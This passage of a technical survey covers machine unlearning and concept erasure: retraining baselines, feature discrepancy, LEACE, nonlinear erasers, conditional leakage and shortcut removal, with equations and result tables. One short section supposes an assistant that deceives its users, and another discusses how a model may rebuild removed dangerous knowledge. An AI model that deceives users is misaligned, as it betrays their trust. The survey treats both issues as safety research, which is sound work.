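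These standards can disagree. For the classifier with 20 broad labels, chance is 5 percent, but the model retrained without boys and girls scored 88 percent. Someone who had never seen a child would probably also recognise one as a person, so the standard of ignorance gives a result similar to retraining here. A person who has never opened the Harry Potter books might also score above chance, for example by guessing from the name that Slytherin's emblem is a snake. A score well below chance is suspicious, because a model must have some information about the right answer to avoid it reliably. Yamashita and colleagues' rule is stricter than any of the three, since it counts even a lucky guess as a failure.

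Models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) studied classifiers that had to forget a whole class. A model retrained without the class spreads its predictions over the remaining classes according to their similarity to it, so a model retrained without deer might label most deer as horses. Many unlearning methods only lower the probability of the forgotten class, and an attack that uses the probabilities of similar classes can expose them. The proposed method instead trains the model to match an estimate of the retrained model's whole distribution. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, its gap to retrained models under this attack was 46 percent smaller than that of the best earlier method.

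Two models can also agree on outputs but differ internally. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons of an unlearned model's activations. Their distance from the original model's activations measures how much unlearning changed them, and their distance from those of retrained models shows whether the change was the right one.

### What a retrained model learns instead

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that an unlearning algorithm may need to learn something new to match a retrained model. They constructed an artificial dataset in which each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a shortcut number s, and a pair of numbers z̃. The shortcut is always cy for some constant c, so it determines the label. The pair is a scaled copy of z = (z₁, z₂), whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The product z₁z₂ is called the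 XOR feature, short for "exclusive or". It depends on whether the two entries agree, so neither entry predicts it alone.

The forget set is a fraction ε of the data.

| Group | Label y | Shortcut s | Pair z̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | z₁z₂ | cy | √ε · z |
| Forget set | −z₁z₂ | cy | √(1−ε) · z |

If ε is 0.01, the product of the two numbers in z̃ has size 0.01 and the same sign as the label in the retain set, but size 0.99 and the opposite sign in the forget set. Weighted by group size, these contribute 0.99 × 0.01 and −0.01 × 0.99, which cancel. A network trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set, which is 1 percent of the data, ends the cancellation and makes the XOR feature useful.

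The network computes

f = as + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)²,

and starts with a = 0 and u = v. Training on all the data increases a and never changes u or v. Retraining on the retain set alone drives u and v apart. The XOR feature grows until the shortcut's relative strength tends to zero, even though the shortcut still predicts every label. (Strength here is the variance of the activations along a feature's direction.) The proof works for any ε between 0 and ½, however small. But it relies on giving the few deleted examples much larger values of z̃, so it doesn't show that deleting 1 percent of ordinary photographs would usually have this effect.

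Common unlearning methods work poorly on this dataset. When one such method trains the model on the forget set with random labels, the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength tends to (1−ε)/(2ε), or 49.5 when ε is 0.01, whereas under retraining it tends to zero. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't change that limit. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same ratio as retraining, but in some settings it takes almost as long as retraining from scratch.

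Two models with identical outputs can have different features, and the difference can appear as soon as someone trains them further. If the output is Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the activation just before the final layer and W contains that layer's weights, then one training step on W using example i changes the output for example j in proportion to φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). When this product differs between the two models, a single step can make their outputs differ.

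To measure such differences in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues train 20 retrained models and apply a method 20 times. They find the main patterns in which the retrained models' activations vary over a shared set of inputs, and group similar patterns into features. Feature t has an average strength wₜ, and ρₜ is its highest correlation with any pattern in the unlearned models. The feature discrepancy D is

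dₜ = √(1 − min(1, ρₜ/γ)²), D = √(Σ(wₜdₜ)²) / √(Σwₜ²),

where γ is the correlation that counts as a full match. If there were two features with strengths 3 and 4, and only the weaker one had a match, D would be 4/5. The measure counts only features that the unlearned models lack. A two-sided version also counts features they should have lost.

In their main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and deleted a fifth of the training data, one CIFAR-100 class from each of the 20 broad groups. After applying eight unlearning methods, they froze each network and trained a new final layer to classify photographs of flowers.

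| Model or method | Accuracy on forget set | Feature discrepancy on flowers | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original model | about 100% | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
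| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Seven of the eight methods nearly eliminated correct answers on the forget set, but their accuracy on flowers was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than the retrained model's. Influence unlearning did well on flowers only because it hardly changed the model. Discrepancy does not perfectly predict the loss on flowers, since NegGrad+ did better than its discrepancy would suggest. Dolgova and colleagues found stronger evidence that the missing features caused the loss by adding them back to the SalUn models. Accuracy on flowers then recovered most of the way, while adding random features did not have this effect.

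They also trained a new final layer on the retain set plus half the forget set. The more a model's features differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy on the whole forget set generally differed from theirs. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the ordinary accuracy measures, but had the largest feature discrepancy on the forget set.

Another experiment came closer to removing a concept. The deleted images, 4.64 percent of the training set, were pictures of sea animals with blue borders and of plants with green borders. Some methods again did well on standard tests but produced models whose features differed from those of retrained models. On a dataset of house numbers, however, most methods produced models that stayed close to the original and differed little from one another.

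Whether a missing new feature counts as a failure depends on the request. If the promise is that the model will behave as if certain data had never existed, the model should match retraining in this respect too. A developer who wants a weapon recipe gone doesn't need the model to gain new features, but the lost accuracy on flowers is a real drawback either way. The measure also requires a group of retrained models, which would be far too expensive for a large language model.

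### Understanding a concept and acting on it

An assistant that has unlearned deceiving its users should still be able to spot a phishing email and explain how Iago lies in Othello. A forget set of texts about deception could damage these abilities. A better forget set would contain situations in which the assistant itself deceives someone, with a retain set of texts in which it detects or discusses deception by others.

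Retraining without the relevant data gives little guidance on what the model should be like after unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues use "concept" and "behaviour" interchangeably, but a language model can learn both what lying is (a concept) and how to lie (a behaviour) from the same novels and news reports. Retraining without those texts would remove the understanding along with the behaviour. The engineer therefore has to specify the desired model directly, including a list of permitted uses to test afterwards.

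Dangerous knowledge raises a similar problem. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. Security professionals also need information that others could misuse, so one forget set cannot suit every user. Yamashita and colleagues' exemption for facts in the prompt partly solves this because the model can still use information that a user supplies, but it also lets users reintroduce forgotten knowledge. Barez and colleagues expect developers to keep revising their targets as they discover new ways for a harmful ability to appear.

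### Rebuilding what was removed

Barez and colleagues object that a model may rebuild dangerous knowledge from what it kept. They base this on a distinction between knowledge, such as a particular fact, and capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten a security exploit may be able to reconstruct it from basic programming concepts.

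*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and named ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. Deleting every explicit statement of a fact may therefore not be enough. Still, all the documents pointed to the same hidden fact, and the city was famous. Working out a chemical synthesis from hints scattered over millions of unrelated pages would be much harder.

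The objection applies to retraining as well, since a model that never saw the exploit could also work it out. It is a good reason not to rely on unlearning alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the dangerous documents in. It has less force for arbitrary facts, because nothing in a programming textbook implies a stranger's phone number. Personal facts that follow statistical patterns are easier to infer. Cooper and colleagues describe a model that has no records of a particular person but infers their health from data on similar people and details in the user's prompt.

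A developer can use multi-hop questions to find which premises the model relies on and add them to the forget set, but each addition removes knowledge that ordinary chemists or programmers use. Alternatively, the developer can accept that the removed knowledge can be rebuilt and aim to make this difficult, so that a user has to supply the missing steps. The protection this gives depends on how well the model reasons, because a gap that stops one model may not stop a more capable one with the same remaining knowledge.

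## Erasing an attribute from a network's internal representations

A company that sorts job applications by profession may want a classifier that cannot use the applicant's gender. Post-hoc erasure tries to provide this without changing the network's weights. It adds a function at one layer that replaces each activation x with an edited activation r(x), so later layers receive only r(x). Ideally, no classifier can predict the attribute from r(x), and r(x) otherwise stays as close to x as possible.

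### Projections found by training classifiers

Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical concepts from BERT with iterative nullspace projection, a method of repeated projections from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It can need many rounds, and each one removes other information too. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags. Twenty rounds removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

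Adversarial projection, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), removes a number of dimensions chosen in advance. It trains a projection to make the attribute harder for a classifier to predict, while training the classifier to predict it better. This method removes fewer dimensions but requires gradient-based training.

### When linear classifiers cannot read an attribute

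LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes the map from a formula. It relies on a theorem about linear guardedness, the property that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that activations have this property if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

Half of the proof uses the convexity of the usual loss functions. With a convex loss, replacing every activation with the mean of its class cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If all the class means are equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and can only make a constant guess, so its loss on the real activations is no lower than that of the best constant guess. For the other half, suppose the means differ and start from the best constant guess under the standard cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect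 to the classifier's weights is then not zero, so some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

Equal class means amount to zero covariance between the activation and the label. Let c be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of x and the label a. If r(x) is a matrix L times x plus a constant, the new covariance is Lc, so L erases the attribute if and only if Lc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition. LEACE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change, the average of ‖r(x) − x‖²:

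r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. P projects onto the direction Wc, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula whitens the activation, finds the part that covaries with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Each new coordinate should be the best approximation to the old one that is uncorrelated with the attribute. Whitening lets an ordinary projection find that approximation, because uncorrelated means perpendicular in whitened space.

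When the attribute has two values, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, mean zero, and the covariance matrix [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. Half the examples have label +1 and mean (1, 0), and the other half have label −1 and mean (−1, 0). Then c = (1, 0), so any suitable map must discard x₁ and build both new coordinates from x₂. Plain projection returns (0, x₂), and the mean squared change is 2, the variance of x₁. Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, LEACE can instead replace x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, which is 0.5x₂. It returns (0.5x₂, x₂), which reduces the mean squared change to 2 − 0.5² = 1.75. Both classes now have mean (0, 0), as guardedness requires, and a later layer that reads the first coordinate receives a value closer on average to the original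 than it would under plain projection.

The same example shows why iterative nullspace projection removes so much. A least-squares classifier trained on these activations has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c, which points along (1, −0.5) rather than (1, 0). After the first projection, the class means are still about 0.9 apart, down from 2. A second projection would make them equal, but only by deleting the one remaining dimension.

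If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, LEACE and plain projection would be the same. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *MidSteer* that LEACE is the same as projecting out the difference between the class means when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. This projection is a common way of suppressing a behaviour in generative models.

### Tests on language models

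Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's last layer, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. Adversarial projection came close to this result, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The researchers compared how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession, such as surgeons. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. Linear guardedness equalises a linear classifier's average score for women and men overall, which doesn't guarantee equal treatment within a profession.

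They also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the maps in layer order because an edit at one layer changes the activations that later layers compute. The table shows the prediction error in bits per byte of text. Plain projection in the table is SAL, an earlier method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the error of a guess based only on how common each token is.

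| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | Plain projection | Frequency guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so these models probably depend heavily on part of speech. Plain projection would have exaggerated that dependence, and LEACE may exaggerate it too. Pythia 12B ended up worse than guessing by frequency, which suggests that erasure at every layer damaged more than the target concept. Some maps also made activations grow until the computation failed. LEACE is generally an oblique projection, and such projections can amplify other directions, as Samanta and colleagues also showed. Blending in some plain projection fixed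 the failures.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

Linear guardedness does not stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering an attribute. For example, if the representations of striped animals lie at two opposite corners of a square and those of plain animals lie at the other two, both groups have the same mean. Stripes are then linearly guarded, but a nonlinear classifier can still detect them.

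Nonlinear classifiers can also recover much of an attribute from real activations after LEACE. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to activations from four image models, using celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the map and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photographs. The later layers of a deep network are nonlinear too, so they might also be able to use what LEACE leaves behind.

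One response is to convert the activations into a large set of nonlinear features and erase the attribute linearly there. But Belrose and colleagues report that protection fitted to one family of features (a kernel) transfers poorly to others. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

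### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Nonlinear guardedness is a stricter standard that requires the edited activation z = r(x) to be statistically independent of the attribute a. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculate how much other information can survive it. They measure information in bits. I(z; x) is how much z reveals about the original activation, and I(z; a) is how much it reveals about the attribute. Since the map uses only x,

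I(z; x) = I(z; a) + I(z; x | a).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is at most H(x | a), the uncertainty about x that remains once the attribute is known. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most H(x | a) bits.

Suppose four activations are equally likely, with x₁ and x₂ belonging to women and x₃ and x₄ to men. Identifying one of them takes two bits, and gender accounts for one, so erasing gender leaves at most one bit. A map that sends x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂, reaches this limit. Its output reveals nothing about gender but still separates x₁ from x₂. Chowdhury and colleagues call such maps perfect erasure functions. They reach the limit when both groups have the same set of probabilities, in any order, for example 70 and 30 percent in one group and 30 and 70 percent in the other.

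If women's two activations, x₁ and x₂, occur 70 and 30 percent of the time and men's two occur 50 percent each, no one-to-one pairing works. A random map can still erase gender perfectly by sending x₁ to z₁ five times in seven and to z₂ two times in seven. This makes x₁ and x₂ partly indistinguishable, so less than the maximum information survives. Finding the best random map is computationally hard, so the method approximates it.

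On artificial three-dimensional data, the method reached the limit when the groups matched. When they did not, it erased the attribute perfectly but fell short of the limit. Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE kept much of the other information but leaked the attribute, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the attribute but lost most of the other information. The method also leaked less than the other methods when erasing gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings of online comments, and it kept about as much other information as the nonlinear methods.

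The theory assumes that the set of activations is finite and that no activation occurs in both groups. The map identifies which group an activation belongs to and then relabels it, so it can work only as well as it identifies the group. For real activations, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples, which is difficult when each embedding has 3,072 numbers.

### Nonlinear erasers and their cost

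Obliviator, a method from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Ordinary covariance compares x with a directly. HSIC compares f(x) with g(a) for a large family of smooth functions f and g, and with a rich enough family it is zero only if x and a are independent. For n examples, the estimate is

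HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the similarity between the activations of every pair of examples, L contains the similarity between their attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if examples with the same attribute value tend to have similar activations.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps. First, it trains a small network to reduce the HSIC between the network's output and the attribute, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original activations and, if available, the task labels. Second, it looks for functions of that output that have no covariance with the attribute but relate strongly to the information worth keeping. These functions provide the input for the next round. Measuring accuracy on the attribute and the task after every round gives a curve showing how much task accuracy is lost as the attribute is erased.

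Akbari and colleagues tested this on the biographies and on two tasks with tweets, where they erased race as inferred from dialect. They trained several nonlinear classifiers to recover the attribute and reported the accuracy of the best one. On a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, that accuracy was still 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but fell to chance after Obliviator. With task labels, erasure reduced accuracy on the tweet tasks only slightly. Erasing gender from the biographies reduced task accuracy much less with activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than with BERT's, so part of the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender and profession. In a separate test, the loss grew as the researchers made the sample more skewed, for instance by taking most happy tweets from one dialect and most sad tweets from the other.

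In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham drop the task labels and simplify the objective. They train an encoder that turns x into z and a decoder that reconstructs x from z and the attribute a. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between z and a. Since the decoder receives a separately, z doesn't need to contain it, but z must contain everything else the decoder needs.

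If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of a, then z keeps exactly H(x | a) bits, the maximum that Chowdhury and colleagues derived. The proof assumes that x combines the attribute with other content independent of it. This is an idealisation, because the share of women differs between professions, so someone's profession reveals something about their gender. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach a solution that meets both conditions.

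The table compares the two methods on the biographies, at similar levels of gender leakage. Chance accuracy for predicting gender is about 56 percent. The ranges for Obliviator mainly reflect whether it used profession labels.

| Source of activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
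| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The new method keeps more in every row, although gender is still somewhat readable in the LLaMA row. These figures come from classifiers trained to recover the erased attribute, so a stronger classifier might recover more.

The decoder can also change an attribute. Simai and colleagues used it to turn toxic states in the language model Qwen2.5-7B into non-toxic ones. A toxicity score for the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at a mild setting and 0.018 at a strong one. The strong setting roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unmodified model.

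### Leakage within each class

An attribute can be unreadable across a whole dataset and still readable among people who share a task label. He et al. call this conditional leakage. Their main example is a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals earlier treatment. In their dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of those with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. No eraser can prevent that inference without hiding the diagnosis, so an eraser should be judged by how much more the activations reveal about the tube than the diagnosis does.

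LEACE cannot meet both goals. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 for X-rays that show it and 0 for those that don't, with or without a tube. The average is then 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the others. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. An eraser can equalize them by destroying the score's ability to detect pneumothorax, or by lowering the score of every X-ray with a tube by 0.77, but this shift reveals the tube to anyone who compares patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that whenever the task and the attribute are associated, a linearly guarded activation that keeps a linear signal for the task must leak the attribute within at least one class. Nonlinear erasers have the same problem, even if they make the activation completely independent of the attribute.

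SPLINCE (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between activations and the task label. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because the task signal it preserves makes leakage within classes unavoidable. For a two-valued attribute, it also deletes the same direction as LEACE, so an unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions when retrained on either method's output.

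He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the means only within each class. It computes the covariance between activation and tube separately for X-rays with and without pneumothorax, whitens the activations, projects out those two directions and unwhitens. The hospital needs the tube and pneumothorax labels to fit the map but not to apply it. By design, the map keeps any information about the tube that the diagnosis provides. The table shows AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

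| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, given the diagnosis, better of two attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the activations passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the map, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reached 0.771. Task-conditional LEACE leaks about as much, but it recovers three quarters of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE. Neither map stops nonlinear attackers, so the main benefit of the task-conditional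 version is better diagnosis.

Part of the remaining linear leakage comes from fitting the map on one sample and using it on another. Only about 100 X-rays in each fitting sample showed a tube without pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. When the researchers fitted the maps on the released activations themselves, a linear attacker given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes after LEACE, but scored close to chance after the task-conditional version. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups, increased conditional leakage to nonlinear attackers by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

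Conditional leakage also persisted for the celebrity photographs, where LEACE left more than 90 percent of it in all four models. The remedy helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Averaged over all 85 pairs, its advantage for linear classifiers was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

### The network behind the map

Akbari and colleagues note that post-hoc methods leave the underlying model's parameters unchanged. The layers before the map still compute the attribute, so anyone who has the weights can remove the map and read the attribute. This matters a great deal to a company that publishes its model, but less to a hospital that shares only edited activations, because recipients never see the original ones.

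Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a developer can merge a linear map into the model's weight matrices, which avoids extra computation. Users of the merged model have no separate step to skip. However, the earlier layers still encode the attribute, and a new classifier can detect it there.

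## Making a classifier stop relying on an attribute

A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on marks identifying the hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes skin-cancer classifiers that treat a plaster in the picture as a sign of a harmless mole.

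Test images from the same hospitals carry the same marks, so a classifier that relies on those marks can still score well on an ordinary test. Researchers instead measure accuracy on images where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. One common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group when the test images are grouped by both label and attribute.

The goal is more modest than erasure. The network may go on encoding the hospital mark, provided the mark no longer affects the diagnosis.

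### Measuring sensitivity

Let a be the activation at some layer, f the part of the network above it, and h the concept's direction at that layer. The sensitivity is

S = ∇f(a) · h,

the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along h. Kim and colleagues counted only how often S is positive. A classifier that does not use the concept should score about one half, but so would one whose output rises sharply for half the images and falls sharply for the rest. The size of S matters as well.

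Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Ferrari*, define sensitivity on the input instead:

s = average of ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖.

f is the whole network, and δ is random noise on the pixels or table columns that contain the feature and zero everywhere else. They estimate the average from 20 random draws. The measure requires no retrained reference, which is hard to produce for a feature. Covering the mouth in face photographs with noise lowered accuracy from 96 to 76 percent, and covering it with black pixels lowered accuracy to 68 percent.

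Their unlearning method adjusts the weights to reduce the sensitivity s. They designed it for federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data, so it uses only the data of the organisation that requests the unlearning. The method requires someone to specify where the feature is. When the feature was the mouth, sensitivity fell from 0.96 to 0.09, close to the retrained model's 0.07.

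They also tested the method on digits whose colour had become a shortcut. Accuracy rose from 64.9 to 84.3 percent on digits without the colour bias and fell from 98.9 to 84.6 percent on biased digits. The nearly equal scores suggest that the model no longer relied much on colour, but both were well below the 98 percent or so that a retrained model reached on each set. Lowering sensitivity to colour probably did little to teach the network about shape, which would fit Dolgova and colleagues' finding that unlearned models lack features a retrained model acquires.

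A model can also easily have low sensitivity without being a useful classifier, since one that gives the same answer to every image has a sensitivity of zero. When Gu and colleagues left out the division by ‖δ‖, their model collapsed into predicting a single class.

### Correcting the training examples

For a hospital mark, the corrected copies z̃ in the method of Warnecke and colleagues would be the original X-rays z with the mark painted out. The first-order update changes the weights by

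Δ = −τ (Σ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ∇ℓ(z)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss at the current weights and τ is a step size that the engineer has to tune. The second-order update replaces τ with H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, each example is a number y, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². After training on 0, 0, 0 and 8, θ is 2, their mean. An engineer then corrects the 8 to 0. At θ = 2, the gradient is 2 for the corrected example and −6 for the original, a difference of 8. Each of the four examples contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H is 4. The second-order update is −8/4 = −2, which moves θ to 0, the value retraining would give. The first-order update with τ = 0.1 moves θ only to 1.2. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights change, so even the second-order update is an approximation, and the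 Hessian is too large to store.

Warnecke and colleagues inserted a telephone number into the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a small language model on it until the number was its most likely completion. Both updates used ordinary phrases from the book in place of the digits and made the number impossible to extract, whereas standard fine-tuning did not.

Their image experiment tested whether the updates could correct wrong labels. They swapped some labels between pairs of classes such as "cat" and "truck", which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 87 percent to about 77 percent. With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates brought accuracy close to its original level. The first-order update took about 10 seconds, compared with over 15 minutes for retraining. With 10,000 wrong labels, neither update could restore the original accuracy.

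None of these experiments involved an image shortcut, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, object that the method mainly suits tables. Blanking a column is easy, but removing a mark from thousands of X-rays requires finding it in each one. Xu and colleagues automate this by training a second network to mask each image, hiding the attribute from an adversary while keeping what the classifier needs. The classifier then trains on the masked images. Their approach requires an attribute label for each training image. Masking random patches requires no labels, but *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) warns that in medical images it may cover the small signs a diagnosis depends on.

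### Penalising sensitivity along a concept direction

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) reduce S directly. Their method, RR-ClArC, needs only a yes-or-no label for whether an image has the attribute, so it can handle attributes that have no location, such as the brightness of a particular scanner's images.

The method first computes the direction

h = Σ(a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

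where t is 1 for images with the attribute and 0 for the others, and bars denote averages. Apart from scale, this is the covariance vector c that LEACE uses. Most earlier work took the weights of a linear classifier instead, which can point elsewhere because they also compensate for correlated noise. In one network, Dreyer and colleagues added the attribute to images and measured the average change in the activations. Its cosine with h was over 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' directions.

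The method then fine-tunes the network on its usual loss plus

λ (∇f(a(x)) · h)².

If f were linear with weights w, the penalty would be λ(w·h)². The product w·h is proportional to the covariance between the output and the attribute label, so the penalty would be zero exactly when images with and without the attribute had the same average score.

In three of the four experiments, Dreyer and colleagues inserted an artificial attribute into training images of only one class. They inserted it into every test image, so it misled the classifier on the other classes. In the fourth, the attribute was already in the photos: the classifier used collars as a shortcut for deciding that a celebrity's hair was not blonde. The table gives accuracy for VGG-16, an older image classifier.

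| Task and attribute | Without attribute, before | Without attribute, after | With attribute, before | With attribute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brightness | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Skin lesions, hidden pixel pattern | 76.2% | 74.3% | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 68.7% | 68.5% | 43.5% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour, collar (first two columns: ordinary test set) | 93.7% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% |

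The method almost eliminated the bone-age shortcut but recovered only about half of the lost accuracy on skin lesions. Two other networks also improved on misleading images, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 5.5 points.

An older method, P-ClArC, needs no fine-tuning. At test time it sets each activation's component along h to the average for images without the attribute. P-ClArC worked about as well for bone age, but in the hair-colour task it reduced VGG-16's ordinary accuracy to 56.6 percent. It also affects every class. A timestamp is a shortcut for recognising a tench, a kind of fish, but related features help the network recognise digital clocks, and P-ClArC made it worse at recognising clocks and similar objects. Dreyer and colleagues could apply their penalty to "tench" alone and preserve accuracy on the other classes.

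Collecting the labels can take a lot of work. Pahde and colleagues reduce it by computing h from a few known examples, ranking all other images by h·a(x), and asking a person to check the top-ranked ones. They then recompute h from the corrected labels and repeat. They used this method on medical data to find features such as rulers, plasters and pacemakers.

### Training against probes at several layers

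Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, use a separate concept dataset instead of labelling the attribute in the training set. The concept images may be quite different from the training images. For example, they used letters with and without stripes to remove the concept of stripes from a digit classifier.

For each chosen layer k, they fit a linear probe to the concept dataset by finding

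v*ₖ = the v that minimises [average probe loss + (λ/2)‖v‖²],

and train the whole network to minimise

task loss + γ Σₖ ‖v*ₖ‖².

The length of v*ₖ indicates how much information about the concept the probe can use. If the dataset has equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, the best probe is zero exactly when the two groups have equal mean activations. This is Belrose and colleagues' condition for linear guardedness. Training changes the network's weights so that its activations on the concept dataset come closer to meeting this condition. The network could also shorten v*ₖ just by enlarging its activations, so Klochkov and colleagues normalise them.

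The choice of layers to probe matters. Klochkov and colleagues trained classifiers on digits with stripes whose angle revealed the answer, then tested them on plain digits. In a network that narrows sharply towards the end, using a probe at the last layer alone gave 84 percent accuracy. Adding one at the widest middle layer raised this to about 98 percent. They suggest that narrowing mixes the concept with other features, so it is best to remove the concept before the network narrows.

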